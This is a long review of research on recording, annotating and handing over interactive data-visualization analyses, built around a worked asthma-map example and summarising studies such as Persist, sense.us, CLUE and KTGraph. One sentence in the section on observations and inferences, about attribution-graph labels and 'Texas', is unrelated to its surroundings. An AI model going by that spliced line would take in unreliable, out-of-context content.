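Keeping every version can take up too much storage. Heer and colleagues note that a view often depends only on a subset or summary of the data, so saving an extract may be enough. The asthma map needs one row for each of 240 districts, even if the admissions register behind it has millions of records. However, with only those 240 rows, the colleague could not check how the analyst calculated the rates or look at children separately. Heer and colleagues also note that users may want old views to update when the data changes. This suits a health department that opens the same map every month for the latest figures, but someone checking a published caption needs the figures the analyst saw.

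Finally, the software may change. siibra-explorer puts a version number on part of its encoded state so that newer releases can still read older links. According to Interactive Atlas Viewer's *URL parsing*, version 2.0.0 of the viewer changed how it stored the camera position and selected regions. Its developers expected old addresses to keep working but told users to update their bookmarks anyway, which nobody can do for a link in a printed article. Gadhave recommends archiving the computing environment of code-based analyses in containers, which package a program with the other software it needs. The asthma analyst could use a container to preserve the display along with the March table.

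### Selecting by identity or by rule

The invented address stores the selection as a rule, the limits of the rectangle, but it could instead list the 14 districts by their codes. Both versions highlight the same districts on the March release, but they can highlight different ones when the analyst switches the display to 2025. The table below also includes the third kind of selection, in which the program runs its cluster-finding algorithm again. In this example, the algorithm found the same 14 districts in 2024, and a boundary change has since abolished one district and created another.

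| Districts | What happens between 2024 and 2025 | By identity | By rectangle | By cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of the original 14 | Stay inside the rectangle | Selected | Selected | Selected |
| 2 of the original 14 | Particle levels fall from 15 to 13, still close to the others | Selected | Not selected | Selected |
| 2 of the original 14 | Admissions fall from 40 to 12 | Selected | Not selected | Not selected |
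| 1 of the original 14 | Abolished | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 3 others | Rise into the rectangle | Not selected | Selected | Selected |
| 1 new district | Appears inside the rectangle | Not selected | Selected | Selected |
| **Total selected** | | **13** | **13** | **15** |

Selecting by identity and selecting by rectangle each give 13 districts, but the two selections share only nine. A colleague who compared just the totals would miss the difference.

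Gadhave and colleagues rate selection by identity as the least useful for reusing an analysis, but it has an advantage for checking an old claim. The rectangle selects only districts with at least 25 admissions per 10,000 residents, so applying it to the 2025 data can't show that admissions have fallen in the districts named in 2024. The list of codes shows that they fell sharply in two of those districts. Storing both the list and the rule would be safest, along with reporting any differences between the districts they select.

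### Inferring the rule

An analyst who drags a rectangle around a knot of points may not care about its exact edges. Gadhave and colleagues built a prototype that tries to work out what she meant. It runs several algorithms with different settings on the data and collects the patterns that they find, such as clusters, outliers, correlations and ranges. When the analyst selects some points, the program compares her selection S with each pattern P using Jaccard similarity:

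J(S, P) = |S ∩ P| / |S ∪ P|

The program scores each pattern by dividing the number of items in both the pattern and the analyst's selection by the number in either. Suppose an analyst drags a rectangle that selects 12 of the 14 districts in a cluster and three others. The cluster scores 12 / (15 + 14 − 12), or about 0.71. A pattern of six outliers, four of them in her selection, scores 4 / 17, or about 0.24. The program therefore ranks the cluster first. If she confirms it, the program stores the algorithm, its settings and properties of the cluster such as its centre. The score works less well when the sets differ greatly in size. If she had clicked on three districts, all of them in the cluster, the cluster would score only 3 / 14, or about 0.21.

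Later steps depend on this choice, because if the analyst filters out or labels the selected points, the program does the same to whatever the stored selection picks out in the new data. The prototype shows which points have appeared, disappeared or moved, and marks each replayed step with a question mark until the analyst approves it. In one test, part of a cluster that the analyst had removed broke away and moved down the plot. The program by default treated the two parts as one large cluster, but the analyst might have wanted to remove both, only one, or neither. The data couldn't show which she wanted, so she had to reject the step and choose again.

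A workflow that mixes the two kinds of rule can partly fail when the data change. Gadhave and colleagues plotted each country's new COVID-19 cases against its new deaths for January 2021 and selected the outliers as a pattern. They then used rectangles to sort the outliers into categories such as "High Deaths–Low Cases". By June the numbers had fallen in most countries. The program still found the outliers, but several lay outside all the rectangles and received no category.

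An analyst can also turn one branch of her history into a reusable workflow by deleting the steps she no longer needs. She can then run the workflow on a new table from a Python program. She should share the full history as well, since the workflow leaves out her failed attempts.

The prototype's evaluation was limited. Besides worked examples and artificial datasets, Gadhave and colleagues interviewed four people who regularly analyze data in nursing, public health, surgery and chemical engineering. They watched a demonstration and speculated about how they might use the methods. All thought reusable workflows would help, but two with a strong background in statistics hesitated to rely on the inferred patterns without knowing the algorithm and its settings, which the prototype stores but does not make easy to see. The interviews could not show how often an analyst would notice a wrongly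 replayed selection. The prototype works only with tables and does not handle added or removed columns.

Even a well-made workflow can be used only in programs that can read it, and Gadhave points out that there is no standard way to pass recorded interactions between tools. In *ATWL*, Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) propose a formal language for visual analysis workflows, which they say researchers usually describe in unstructured prose. Formal descriptions could help people compare and reuse strategies across fields.

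### Persist: interactions that survive a rerun

Many analysts work in computational notebooks, which combine code, text and charts in one document. Selections and filters that an analyst makes by hand in a chart disappear when the chart's code runs again. *Persist* (Gadhave, Cutler and Lex, 2024) presents an extension that keeps these selections and filters in JupyterLab, a popular notebook program.

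Persist uses Trrack to record each interaction in a history tree, and saves the tree inside the notebook file. When the user reruns the chart's code, the extension reapplies the interactions from the beginning. It also applies them to the table behind the chart. If the asthma analyst removed an outlier by clicking on it, the code further down the notebook would receive a table without that outlier. A colleague who gets the notebook also gets the steps, which a link to one view would not include.

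The extension also tries to reapply the steps if someone changes the data or the design of the chart. This can fail, for example when an old step deletes a column that the new chart needs. The user then has to undo that step. This kind of error is at least easier to notice than a rectangle that selects the wrong districts.

Gadhave and colleagues compared Persist with Pandas, a widely used Python library for handling tables, by testing 11 students who had some experience of both Python and Pandas. Each student did seven tasks with Persist and seven similar ones with Pandas, using data on avalanches in Utah and on video game sales. The tasks included renaming columns, removing outliers and sorting records into categories. The researchers varied the order and which dataset was used with which tool. The students had a 15-minute tutorial on Persist, and when working with Pandas they could search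 the web or ask ChatGPT.

| | Persist | Pandas |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 75 of 77 | 66 of 77 |
| Partly correct | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Skipped | 0 | 8 |
| Notebooks that ran without errors afterwards | 11 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

On average, the students were at least three times as fast with Persist on every task except the last, in which they read an answer off a ready-made chart and needed neither tool. The differences in speed were statistically significant.

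The evidence that Persist makes notebooks easier to rerun is weaker. Four Pandas notebooks failed, but mostly where a student had skipped a task, so the failures partly reflect unfinished work. In another Pandas notebook, the researchers had to run a piece of code twice to get the right table. They acknowledge that settling whether Persist improves correctness or reproducibility would take a larger study. They also chose operations they expected to suit Persist, though they consider the set representative. They concede that some operations are easier in code.

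The researchers reran the notebooks themselves, and no second analyst tried to interpret one, so the study tested replay but not whether someone else would reach the same conclusion. Some students were uneasy about selecting points with the mouse when the task gave exact limits. One said a person could easily make mistakes with points near the edge, and another found it hard to select exactly the right ones in a crowded plot. Persist would repeat such a mistake every time the notebook ran.

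## Notes attached to views, data and steps

A link or a saved notebook can bring back the 14 selected districts, but a colleague won't know how the analyst interpreted them without a written note. Visualization researchers call such notes annotations. *A Survey on Annotations in Information Visualization* (2024) reports no agreed definition but roughly defines annotations as text or graphics that someone adds to a visualization as extra attributes of data items. This definition leaves out comments on steps, such as the reason for a filter, which may matter more to someone checking the analysis.

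### What a comment is attached to

Suppose the colleague opens the 2024 scatterplot and suspects that hospitals near the motorway counted repeat visits as new admissions. He writes "this cluster is an error". The program has to store what "this" refers to. It can attach the comment to a position on the picture, to the data items shown there, or to the step in the history at which he wrote it. The table shows what happens to the comment after each of three changes. In the last one, the health service corrects its admissions figures, which leaves only 12 of the 14 districts inside the analyst's rectangle.

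| Anchor | Zooming in | Switching to the map | Correcting the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the screen | Marks whatever has moved into that spot | Marks an unrelated part of the map | Marks the same spot, whichever districts are there now |
| Data, as a list of 14 codes | Marks the 14 districts | Marks the 14 districts | Marks the 14, two of them now outside the cluster |
| Data, as the limits of the rectangle | Marks the 14 districts | Marks the 14 districts | Marks the 12 still inside |
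| Step in the history | Stays with the view before the zoom | Stays with the scatterplot | Stays with the step, but needs the old table to show the old picture |

A program can easily avoid the failure on zooming by storing a drawn circle as a shape in the plot, so that the circle moves and grows with the points. Heer and Shneiderman, in *Interactive Dynamics for Visual Analysis*, point out that such a drawing may still become meaningless after filtering or aggregation. For example, if the colleague merges the districts into counties, his circle may surround a single dot for a county that contains only three of the 14 districts.

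A note anchored to data can also stay attached when the chart type changes. In *AnnoGram*, Rahman, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues (2025) extended a chart specification language so that a chart's author can give a note a target, such as every value above a threshold. They applied one specification to three types of chart, and the program found suitable places for the notes in each. They observe that most tools still treat annotations as overlays, and that many people export charts to programs such as PowerPoint to add notes by hand, which breaks the link to the data. They rated their prototype above eight existing tools, but the ratings were their own judgements, not the results of user tests.

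After a correction to the data, both data anchors still lead to real districts, but the comment may no longer be true, because the correction may have removed the error that the colleague suspected. For *Annotating BI Visualization Dashboards*, Elias and Bezerianos (2012) interviewed business intelligence experts and designed a prototype in which annotations have properties such as a lifetime and validity. The colleague could use such a property to limit his comment to the March release of the table.

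Attaching a comment to a step best preserves what the analyst was looking at when he wrote it. However, someone who later finds the same 14 districts on the map would not see the comment unless the program also listed comments from other steps.

### sense.us: comments on saved views

*Supporting Asynchronous Collaboration for Interactive Visualization* (Heer, 2008) describes sense.us, a website where people discussed 150 years of US census data. Heer built it with Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, and they first published it in 2007. One display showed the share of the labour force in each occupation from 1850 to 2000. The site attached each comment to the view the user had open when writing it, and anyone could restore that view by clicking on the comment.

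The link also worked in the other direction, so when someone reached a view by exploring, any comments other people had already made on it appeared beside it. The site identified each view by the items on display, plus settings such as the scale of the axis, so that it could recognise a view that people had reached in different ways. In the laboratory studies, 28.2% of unique visits were to views that people had reached through two or more different combinations of settings. The method assumed fixed data, so the identifiers might need recalculating after an update.

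Users could also draw arrows, ovals and text on a transparent layer over the chart. Each drawing was anchored to positions on the picture and appeared only with its comment, over its original view. Zooming or changing the chart therefore couldn't misplace a drawing, but the drawing also couldn't carry over to another chart. To compare views, a user could save several in a named trail and drag links to them into a comment. One user collected occupations that men had once dominated and women had since entered, and shared the trail as "Women's Rise".

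The researchers ran a pilot with six members of their own team, then two laboratory studies with 12 people each, and finally a three-week trial on IBM's internal network. They sorted the resulting comments into overlapping categories:

| Content | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Observation about the data | 80.6% |
| Question | 38.1% |
| Hypothesis | 35.5% |
| Problem with how the data were named or collected | 15.7% |
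| Reference to another view | 14.2% |
| Joke or other social remark | 9.0% |

More than nine in ten hypotheses came with an observation, so a reader could usually see what a hypothesis was meant to explain. Some users also supplied evidence. When several people tried to explain why dentists had become a smaller part of the labour force, one suggested that fluoride in the water had reduced the need for them. Another linked to a view showing that dental technicians had increased as dentists declined, which suggested that the work had moved from one occupation to the other.

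Discussion was usually short, however. Excluding the pilot, deleted tests and the researchers' own contributions, 140 of the 195 comments started a new thread and 55 were replies, so most opening comments got no answer in their own thread. A doubt like "this cluster is an error" might have stayed there without anyone confirming or rejecting it.

People rated other users' comments 4.46 out of 5 on average for usefulness in exploring the data. They rated other users' drawings lower, at 3.2, and some thought a drawing was unnecessary when words could identify the trend. These studies measured what people wrote and liked, but not whether their explanations were correct.

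### Storing what someone points at as a query

In sense.us, 88.6% of the drawings pointed to particular data items or trends. Heer concluded that it might be worth limiting how freely people can draw so that annotations work on changing data and in different charts. With Maneesh Agrawala and Wesley Willett, Heer built a system that stores a selection as a database query and attaches the annotation to that query. For the asthma cluster, the query would select particle levels from 14 to 22 and admissions from 25 to 60, the same limits as in the analyst's link.

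The system can apply the query to any chart of the same table. In one example, a user selected an area on a map of homicides in Los Angeles and then switched to a plot of dates against victims' ages. The same homicides stayed selected. Because the new plot had no axes for latitude or longitude, the system added a small histogram of each, with the selected range marked, so that a reader could still see the rule behind the selection.

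A user can also generalise a query, which Heer calls query relaxation. Clicking repeatedly on one homicide selects everything from the same day, then the same week, then the same month. The user can also choose an attribute and select every item that shares its value with the original selection. Suppose the colleague thinks that the asthma error comes from the way certain hospital trusts count admissions. He could widen his comment to cover every district served by a trust that appears in the cluster:

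`trust IN (SELECT trust FROM districts WHERE particles BETWEEN 14 AND 22 AND admissions BETWEEN 25 AND 60)`

This would also let him test his idea. If those trusts' other districts have ordinary admission rates, the trusts' method of counting is a less likely explanation.

Another reader may not understand such a selection. Heer tested the system on 16 students, who described selections they were shown and made selections to match written descriptions. They described the rule correctly 75% of the time, and in another 4% of cases gave a different rule that picked out the same items. When someone had drawn a rectangle and then generalised it by category, only 39% of descriptions were correct. A common mistake was to combine the two conditions, which in the asthma example would mean reading the comment as referring only to districts inside the rectangle.

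When students used generalisation, 89% of their selections had the right structure, compared with 57% when they didn't. Generalisation was optional and they used it for only 15% of the tasks, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks suited it. A selection that is easy to make may still be hard for the next person to read. A program could reduce this risk by showing a plain description of the query next to the comment, and Heer's system can generate simple descriptions.

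Heer also suggests omitting an annotation from the list when the reader's filters exclude all the data its query would select. This keeps the list relevant, but a reader who had filtered out the 14 districts would not learn that anyone had doubted them.

### Turning a history into a story

Few readers want to go through every step of someone else's analysis. In *From Visual Exploration to Storytelling and Back Again*, Gratzl, Lex and colleagues (2016) propose a model for making a presentation from a history while keeping it linked to the analysis. They call the model CLUE, for capture, label, understand and explain. In the asthma example, the program would capture every action, including those that led nowhere. The analyst would label the steps that mattered with bookmarks, tags or notes. She or a colleague could go back through the history to understand how she reached the result, and she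 could then explain it in a series of slides.

Each slide refers to a saved state and can include text, arrows and boxes. The program positions these relative to parts of the chart, such as data points, so an arrow can still point to its target when the slide opens on a different screen. To move between slides, the program finds a path through the history and performs the actions along it, skipping any that cancel out. A reader can leave the slides at any point and continue the analysis from there on a new branch.

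Gratzl and colleagues recreated two figures from a published analysis of cancer subtypes, following the figure captions and a supplementary video, and made an interactive story out of the steps. However, they used data from the original study and a visualization technique that some of them had helped to develop. They demonstrated their model with this and one other scenario, but did not test whether outside readers understood or checked a story better.

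An author who picks a few steps for a story leaves others out. The program can automatically make slides from the current state and the states that led to it. For the published asthma plot, this gives s₀ → s₁ → s₄ → s₅, which skips both income plots because they are on a separate branch. The analyst would have to add them herself. She can also put the slides in a different order from the original steps. A story that begins with the motorway and then introduces particle levels would suggest that she had a hypothesis from the start, when she tried income first.

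A reader of a CLUE story can still recover the missing steps, which would be impossible with a set of screenshots, but has to look for them because CLUE hides the history during a presentation. Gratzl and colleagues also suggest using notes and bookmarks to recommend steps for a story, which would favour the steps the analyst already considered important. CLUE doesn't record edits to the slides, so a reader couldn't find out whether the analyst had included the income plots and later removed them.

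### What was seen, what was inferred, and why

The colleague's comment that the cluster is an error is an inference. He doesn't say what he saw that made him suspicious, or why he was looking at those districts. A fuller note would give the observation, inference and rationale separately, because a reader has to check each differently.

| Content | Example | How to check it | Most useful anchor |
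|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | "These 14 districts have at least 25 admissions per 10,000 residents" | Restore the view and count | The data items |
| Inference | "The hospitals counted repeat visits as new admissions" | Look for other evidence, such as hospital records | The data items, with links to supporting views |
| Rationale | "I hid small districts because a few admissions can double their rate" | Judge the reason and compare it with the recorded steps | The step |

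An attribution graph's labels need the same care, since calling a group of features "Texas" is an inference from the passages that activate them.

People seem to write down observations and inferences more readily than reasons. The sense.us researchers categorized comments after reading them, and none of their categories covered why someone had chosen a filter or a view. Gadhave and colleagues suggest using notes to record assumptions and known errors in the data, which a program typically can't capture automatically. Developers have provided places for such notes. Cutler and colleagues, for instance, included an annotation field in every Trrack history entry, but these fields help readers only if people fill them in.

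Logs rarely fill this gap because the same action can have many reasons. If the asthma analyst switches from 2023 to 2024, she may want the latest figures, she may have heard that the 2023 figures were incomplete, or she may be looking for a year with a pattern. The log entry is identical in each case, although the last reason would make the finding much weaker. More detailed logging doesn't solve this. Ragan and colleagues cite a system called Glass Box that recorded all low-level events on an analyst's computer, but interpreting the logs remained an open problem.

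A program can sometimes infer that someone meant to select a whole cluster, but it has much less evidence to use when the reason depends on knowledge of hospitals or asthma. In *Literate Visualization*, a talk that looked back at the CLUE stories, Lex (2021) said, "We solved the WHAT, but not the WHY". Lex proposed that programs infer intentions based on patterns and that people annotate the intentions specific to their field.

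Writing notes takes effort from the analyst, while most of the benefit goes to someone else. An analyst who performed 350 actions, the median in the Tableau logs, and spent 20 seconds explaining each one would need almost two hours. Even a short comment can be too much trouble. In the sense.us studies, people often said aloud that something was interesting without posting a comment.

It probably makes more sense for the program to ask for reasons only when the analyst sets a cut-off, abandons a branch, or saves a view for publication. Four notes would take her less than a minute and a half and would cover the choices that a sceptical reader is most likely to question. Ragan and colleagues cite a finding that saving a file marked important milestones in cybersecurity analysts' work, so a save may be a good time to ask.

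The analyst should write these notes as she works, because by the time she publishes she knows which choices gave her the result and may remember her reasons for them as better than they were. Readers can use the history as a partial check on the notes. If she wrote that she had settled on 5,000 residents before looking at the plot, but the history shows that she tried 2,000 first and the cluster disappeared, a reader has good reason to ask her about it.

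## Whether a recorded history helps the next analyst

If the colleague cannot question the asthma analyst, he has to rely on what she recorded. Researchers have tested such records in several experiments, mostly with students and in sessions of an hour or two. They have measured speed, memory, confidence and how much of the data people looked at, but rarely whether the next person was right to accept or reject a conclusion, which matters most to a sceptical reader.

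### Working out someone's reasoning from a log

In *Recovering Reasoning Process From User Interactions* (2009), Dou, Jeong and colleagues asked how much of an analyst's thinking an outsider could reconstruct. Ten financial analysts, averaging almost ten years' experience, spent 20 minutes looking for suspicious bank transfers in WireVis, a display that links accounts, dates and keywords. The researchers had invented the 300 transfers and planted nine suspicious cases among them. The analysts thought aloud, and the researchers used the recordings to write an account of what each one did and why.

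Four students then tried to produce the same account from the logs alone. They knew WireVis but had no training in fraud detection. They viewed each log in two purpose-built displays and spent about 24 minutes on it, including writing notes. They had to identify the analyst's strategies (such as looking for accounts that combine "Mexico" with "Pharmaceuticals"), the methods used to carry out each strategy, and the findings.

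| | Recovered | With half credit for partly wrong answers | Accuracy after counting false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 60% | 71% | 55% |
| Methods | 60% | 73% | 58% |
| Findings | 79% | 82% | 76% |

The figure for findings is less impressive than it looks, because a student got credit for noticing that the analyst had made a decision at a certain point, without having to say whether the analyst had judged the transfer suspicious. In the asthma example, the colleague would know when the analyst had made up her mind about the motorway districts, but not what she had decided. The analysts in the study also had to stop and write down each transfer they examined, which left gaps in the log, and the students said they often looked for these gaps first. Dou and colleagues reply that analysts pause to take notes in real work too.

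The students did especially badly on the methods of two analysts who had looked for spikes in a graph of transfers over time. The log displays didn't include that graph, so the students couldn't see what the analysts were reacting to. A log of the asthma session would have the same weakness if it recorded the rectangle but couldn't restore the scatterplot underneath.

### Remembering one's own analysis

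The analyst herself may not be a much better source. In *Helping Users Recall Their Reasoning Process*, Lipford, Stukes and colleagues (2010) interviewed ten analysts immediately after a 20-minute WireVis session. (Their backgrounds match those in Dou and colleagues' study, so they were probably the same people.) The analysts described their strategies well, giving 23 correct accounts. But of their 27 accounts of methods, only one was correct, 21 were incomplete and five were guesses. They tended to overlook dead ends and changes of plan, and when they got stuck, they went back to describing what they had meant to do. One analyst remembered seeing a spike but forgot the odd combination of three keywords that had led to her finding.

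About a year later, the researchers ran a second study with ten analysts, two of whom had taken part before. This time the analysts described their work from memory and then again while looking at a display of their own log. With the log, they added details about their strategies and talked more about unproductive paths. They also gave an average of about five reasons each for their choices without being asked, after giving almost none from memory. The researchers could check about half of these reasons against what the analysts had said while working, and none of those appeared wrong.

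This is encouraging because logs usually don't record an analyst's reasons. It suggests that an analyst who forgot to write notes could add some later by going through her history. But everyone in the study described the session from memory first, so some of the extra detail may have come from going over it twice. The log also added almost nothing to their accounts of methods. They did sound more confident with it, which Lipford and colleagues consider important for people who have to make recommendations, though a confident analyst can be wrong.

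Even a single picture can jog someone's memory. Ragan, Goodall and Tung (2015), in *Evaluating How Level of Detail of Visual History Affects Process Memory*, gave 43 students 40 minutes to search 100 invented documents for a link between arms dealing and a disease. The students could move documents around the screen, highlight text, write notes and draw connecting lines. Afterwards they had to describe, step by step, what they had done. While they did so, each saw one of four versions of their own final screen:

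- the full view
- a reduced view with only document headings, highlighted text and notes
- the layout and colours with no text at all
- a blank screen

The students described their work again six to ten days later, with the same version in front of them. Two raters compared each description with recordings of the session and scored it out of 10. On the day of the session, students with the full view averaged 7.4, those with the reduced view 6.9 and those with a blank screen 5.1. In the later descriptions, the averages were 6.3, 6.2 and 3.9. The reduced view, which had no text, clearly beat the blank screen on only one measure, memory of the main themes on the same day (7.3 against 5.7).

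Each of these views showed only the end of the session, so none was a history in the usual sense. The raters also scored how well students remembered the order of their steps, and no two groups clearly differed on that score. The picture probably helped because the students had arranged the screen themselves. The asthma screenshot might remind the analyst that she had looked at income first, but her colleague has no memory of that step.

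Histories don't always help people with their own work, either. Ragan and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Groth and Streefkerk in which people inspected three-dimensional molecules. It compared having no history, undo and redo, and a history tree, and found no significant difference in people's performance or confidence.

### Querying a history during the analysis

An analyst could also consult her history before she finishes, while she can still change course. Narechania, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing Provenance as an Attribute for Visual Data Analysis*, built a prototype called ProvenanceLens that gives every data item and every column two scores between 0 and 1. Frequency is the number of times the user has interacted with an item, divided by the number for the most-used item. Recency is the position of the latest interaction with that item in the whole sequence,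 divided by the total number of interactions. Suppose that the asthma analyst points at district A, then B, then A again, then C:

| District | Frequency | Recency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/2 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| B | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| C | 1/2 = 0.5 | 4/4 = 1 |

She can use these scores like any other column of the table. For example, she could colour the map by frequency, or filter it to show only the districts she has never opened.

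Sixteen students tried the prototype on a table of films. In the scenario, their mother had chosen five films for a family holiday and left them to choose five more. They answered questions about her history, made their own choices, and then answered questions about their own history. Over 98% of their answers were correct. However, most of the questions, such as whether the mother had ever looked at *Titanic*, could be answered almost directly from the scores. The study had no comparison group without the scores.

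While choosing films, ten of the 16 students either didn't use the scores or found them less useful. One was busy meeting the family's requests, and others thought the scores would matter more in a longer project. The students were sometimes surprised by their own history. When asked which age-rating category they had viewed least, they rated their surprise at 4.2 out of 7 on average. Some had remembered wrongly, but the log may also have counted films that the pointer crossed by accident.

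Narechania and colleagues warn that such a display could encourage confirmation bias. If the most-visited items are the largest and darkest, they may attract still more visits. Reversing the scale, so that neglected items stand out, might counteract this. In separate experiments with over 400 people, Feng, Deng and colleagues (*HindSight*, 2017) marked the parts of a chart each reader had already visited. The marks generally led people to visit more of the data and to remember different insights.

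### Showing a successor what is left to explore

To avoid repeating work, the next analyst needs to know what the first one examined, but may not care about the order. Sarvghad and Tory (2015), in *Exploiting Analysis History to Support Collaborative Data Analysis*, call this dimension coverage, meaning which columns of a table someone has charted, how often and in which combinations. They tested it on sales data with 25 columns and 8,400 rows.

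In their first study, 20 computer science students answered questions about a history of 47 charts that another person had made. Some saw only the charts in order. The others also had a circular diagram of the columns, with curves connecting those that had appeared together.

| | Ordered history only | With coverage diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 13.4 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Average score out of 11 | 6.1 | 10.1 |

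The questions were all about which columns the first analyst had used, and the diagram displays those columns, so it is unsurprising that it helped. It might not have helped with a question such as why the analyst stopped looking at shipping costs.

The second study was closer to real work. Twenty business students continued an analysis whose author had deliberately left some sensible avenues unexplored. Half of them had an ordered history with branches, and half also had a coverage view. (The coverage version included a second panel for data values, but the students used it much less.)

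To measure how far the students followed their predecessor, Sarvghad and Tory turned each question into the set of columns it involved. They compared each set with the set for every question in the original analysis, using a variant of Jaccard similarity, and kept the highest score. Their variant gives a weight of 1.5 to any column the first analyst never used, and counts a match as half if the two people filtered the column differently. Suppose the asthma table also listed smoking rates, which the first analyst never used. If she charted admissions, particle levels and year, and her colleague charted admissions, smoking and year, two columns match. The similarity is then 2 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1.5), or about 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary formula.

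Average similarity was 0.58 with the ordered history alone and 0.33 with the coverage view. Students without the coverage view asked 20 questions identical to the first analyst's, while those with it asked three. All 19 questions that shared nothing with the first analysis came from students with the coverage view. Six of the ten students in that group also looked into slow shipping as a possible cause of lost profit, which the first analyst had missed, compared with two in the other group.

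The difference is large, but the statistical test overstates its certainty because it treats the 341 questions as independent, although each student asked many of them. Sarvghad and Tory also counted less similarity as better coordination, and told students to keep repeated work to a minimum. This measure suits a team that wants to cover new ground, but it is wrong for someone checking a result, who may need to repeat the charts on which the result depends.

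### Taking over an unfinished investigation

Zhao, Glueck and colleagues also studied handovers in which the first analyst leaves a half-solved problem. Their paper, *Supporting Handoff in Asynchronous Collaborative Sensemaking Using Knowledge-Transfer Graphs*, describes KTGraph, a tool in which an investigator builds a diagram of people, places and events and links them to source documents. A timeline lets the next investigator watch how the diagram developed, and tags mark items as important, uncertain or still to do. They compared KTGraph with a version that had the same diagram, comments and document list but no timeline or tags. Both versions showed how often earlier investigators had opened each document.

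In the first phase, 20 graduate students and researchers took over a mystery about a fictional town. Only 11 of the 246 documents contained relevant clues, and the diagram they inherited covered two of these. They had 40 minutes, including up to 10 minutes to study the diagram before explaining what their predecessor had found.

| | With timeline and tags | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and directions understood from the handover (out of 9) | 6.4 | 4.5 |
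| Final account of the mystery (out of 11) | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Further relevant documents linked to the diagram (out of 9) | 4.6 | 2.9 |

Both groups spent just under seven minutes on the inherited diagram, but the first group understood more. Nine of its ten members used the timeline to follow the investigation from the start. But the researchers tested the timeline and tags together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the scores.

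The final account is one of the few measures in these experiments that depends on whether participants were right, because they lost points for wrong hypotheses. But Zhao and colleagues prepared the inherited diagram themselves and put nothing misleading in it, so participants could only benefit from believing everything in it.

In the second phase, eighteen people worked in six teams of three. Team members took turns, each continuing from what the previous person had left. Participants with the timeline and tags again did better, averaging 5.0 against 1.7 on the final account, although each condition had only three teams. This time some predecessors made mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues report that these misled the people who followed. They point out that understanding a predecessor's diagram better doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer if the diagram is misleading.

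Block, Esmaeili and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies in a Collaborative Hand-off*, compared an ordered history directly with a coverage summary. They gave 36 undergraduates 30 minutes to continue an investigation into whether arms dealers had spread a disease, using 103 documents, of which 16 were relevant. All the students got a short note from the previous analyst, who was in fact a researcher acting out an analysis that reached a partly correct conclusion. There were three groups of 12:

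- The control group had only the note.
- The coverage group also had a list of countries, with bars showing what share of the documents about each country the previous analyst had opened.
- The history group also had the previous analyst's searches and highlighted phrases, in order and divided into 11 segments.

Clicking a country or a segment coloured the matching documents. The history group had made half of its searches and panel clicks after about 12 minutes, compared with 17 minutes for the coverage group and almost 19 for the control group. Participants in the history group often clicked through several segments in a row to find out what the predecessor had read. Many of them said they felt overwhelmed. The group typically opened 28.5 documents, compared with 41.5 in the control group. Block and colleagues conclude that the history gave participants a second puzzle, which was to make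 sense of the predecessor's work as well as the documents.

The researchers judged confidence from the students' language in an interview, counting phrases such as "I guess". Most of the history group sounded unsure. The three groups differed significantly overall, but follow-up tests couldn't establish which pairs differed, so the evidence that an ordered history lowers confidence is weak. Lower confidence may not be a fault when the inherited conclusion is only partly correct.

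Block and colleagues favour the coverage summary because it informed people without restricting what they explored. But they found no significant benefit over the note alone, and they rejected their hypothesis that the summary would help students understand the earlier work quickly and move on to other topics. The two panels also differed in content as well as order, since one listed countries and the other listed search terms and quotations. Students had to click on a segment to see which documents belonged to it. A better-designed history might have taken less time to understand.

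### Which record suits which task

The table compares each record with what people had in its absence.

| Record | Compared with | What improved | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of one's own log | Memory alone | Detail and reasons in the analyst's account | Lipford and colleagues |
| Final view of one's own screen | Blank screen | Memory of the process, on the day and a week later | Ragan and colleagues |
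| Coverage view added to an ordered history | Ordered history alone | Knowing what a predecessor examined; asking new questions | Sarvghad and Tory |
| Timeline and tags added to a diagram and visit counts | Diagram and visit counts alone | Understanding the handover; solving the mystery | Zhao and colleagues |
| Coverage panel added to a note | Note alone | No clear improvement | Block and colleagues |
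| Ordered history panel added to a note | Note alone | No clear improvement | Block and colleagues |

Coverage summaries seem best for deciding what to examine next. An ordered history may be more useful when the next analyst has to understand something the previous one built, such as Zhao and colleagues' diagram, and has time set aside to study it. Summaries and histories also seem to work well together. Sarvghad and Tory's students did better with coverage as well as order, and Zhao and colleagues' participants did better with order (and tags) as well as visit counts.

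A coverage summary would show the asthma analyst's colleague which variables she never tried, but he would need the ordered history to tell whether she chose the population cut-off before or after seeing the cluster.

### Whether people copy the path they see

Sarvghad and Tory's results suggest that people with only an ordered history stay close to their predecessor's questions. However, only about 7% of all the questions in their second study were identical to an earlier one. Every student had some kind of history, so the study can't show whether people who see a path follow it more than people who see no history.

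Block and colleagues did have a group without a history. They used two measures, where U is the set of documents the successor opened and A is the set the predecessor opened:

overlap = |U ∩ A| / |A|

independence = |U − A| / |U|

Overlap did not differ significantly between the groups. Independence was significantly lower in the history group than in the control group, meaning that a larger share of the documents its members opened were ones the predecessor had already read. But independence can be lower without any copying if students open fewer documents. Suppose two students each open eight of the predecessor's 15 documents, an overlap of 53%. If one opens 40 documents in total and the other reads more slowly and opens 28, their independence is 80% (32/40) and 71% (20/28). The history group did open fewer documents, which may explain part of the difference.

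Neither measure can distinguish students who copy from those who check. Block and colleagues identified a group who set out to verify the earlier work, often because they didn't trust the note. These students opened 80% of the predecessor's documents, compared with 40% for those who followed up keywords they chose themselves. The keyword group generally got a more complete and accurate picture of the case. Four other students were so worried about bias that they closed the predecessor's material and ignored it for at least the first 15 minutes.

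A reader who shares that worry could look at the data before opening the history. This takes time, but it gives him an independent impression to compare with the analyst's.

### Whether successors accepted the right conclusions

None of these experiments properly tested whether a history helps the next analyst accept a sound conclusion and reject a wrong one. Block and colleagues came closest. The previous analyst in their study was only partly correct, and they scored each student's written report on whether it recognised the errors. The scores didn't differ systematically between the groups. But one researcher did all the scoring, the reports varied greatly in style and completeness, and the team concluded that its measures were too coarse to detect meaningful differences.

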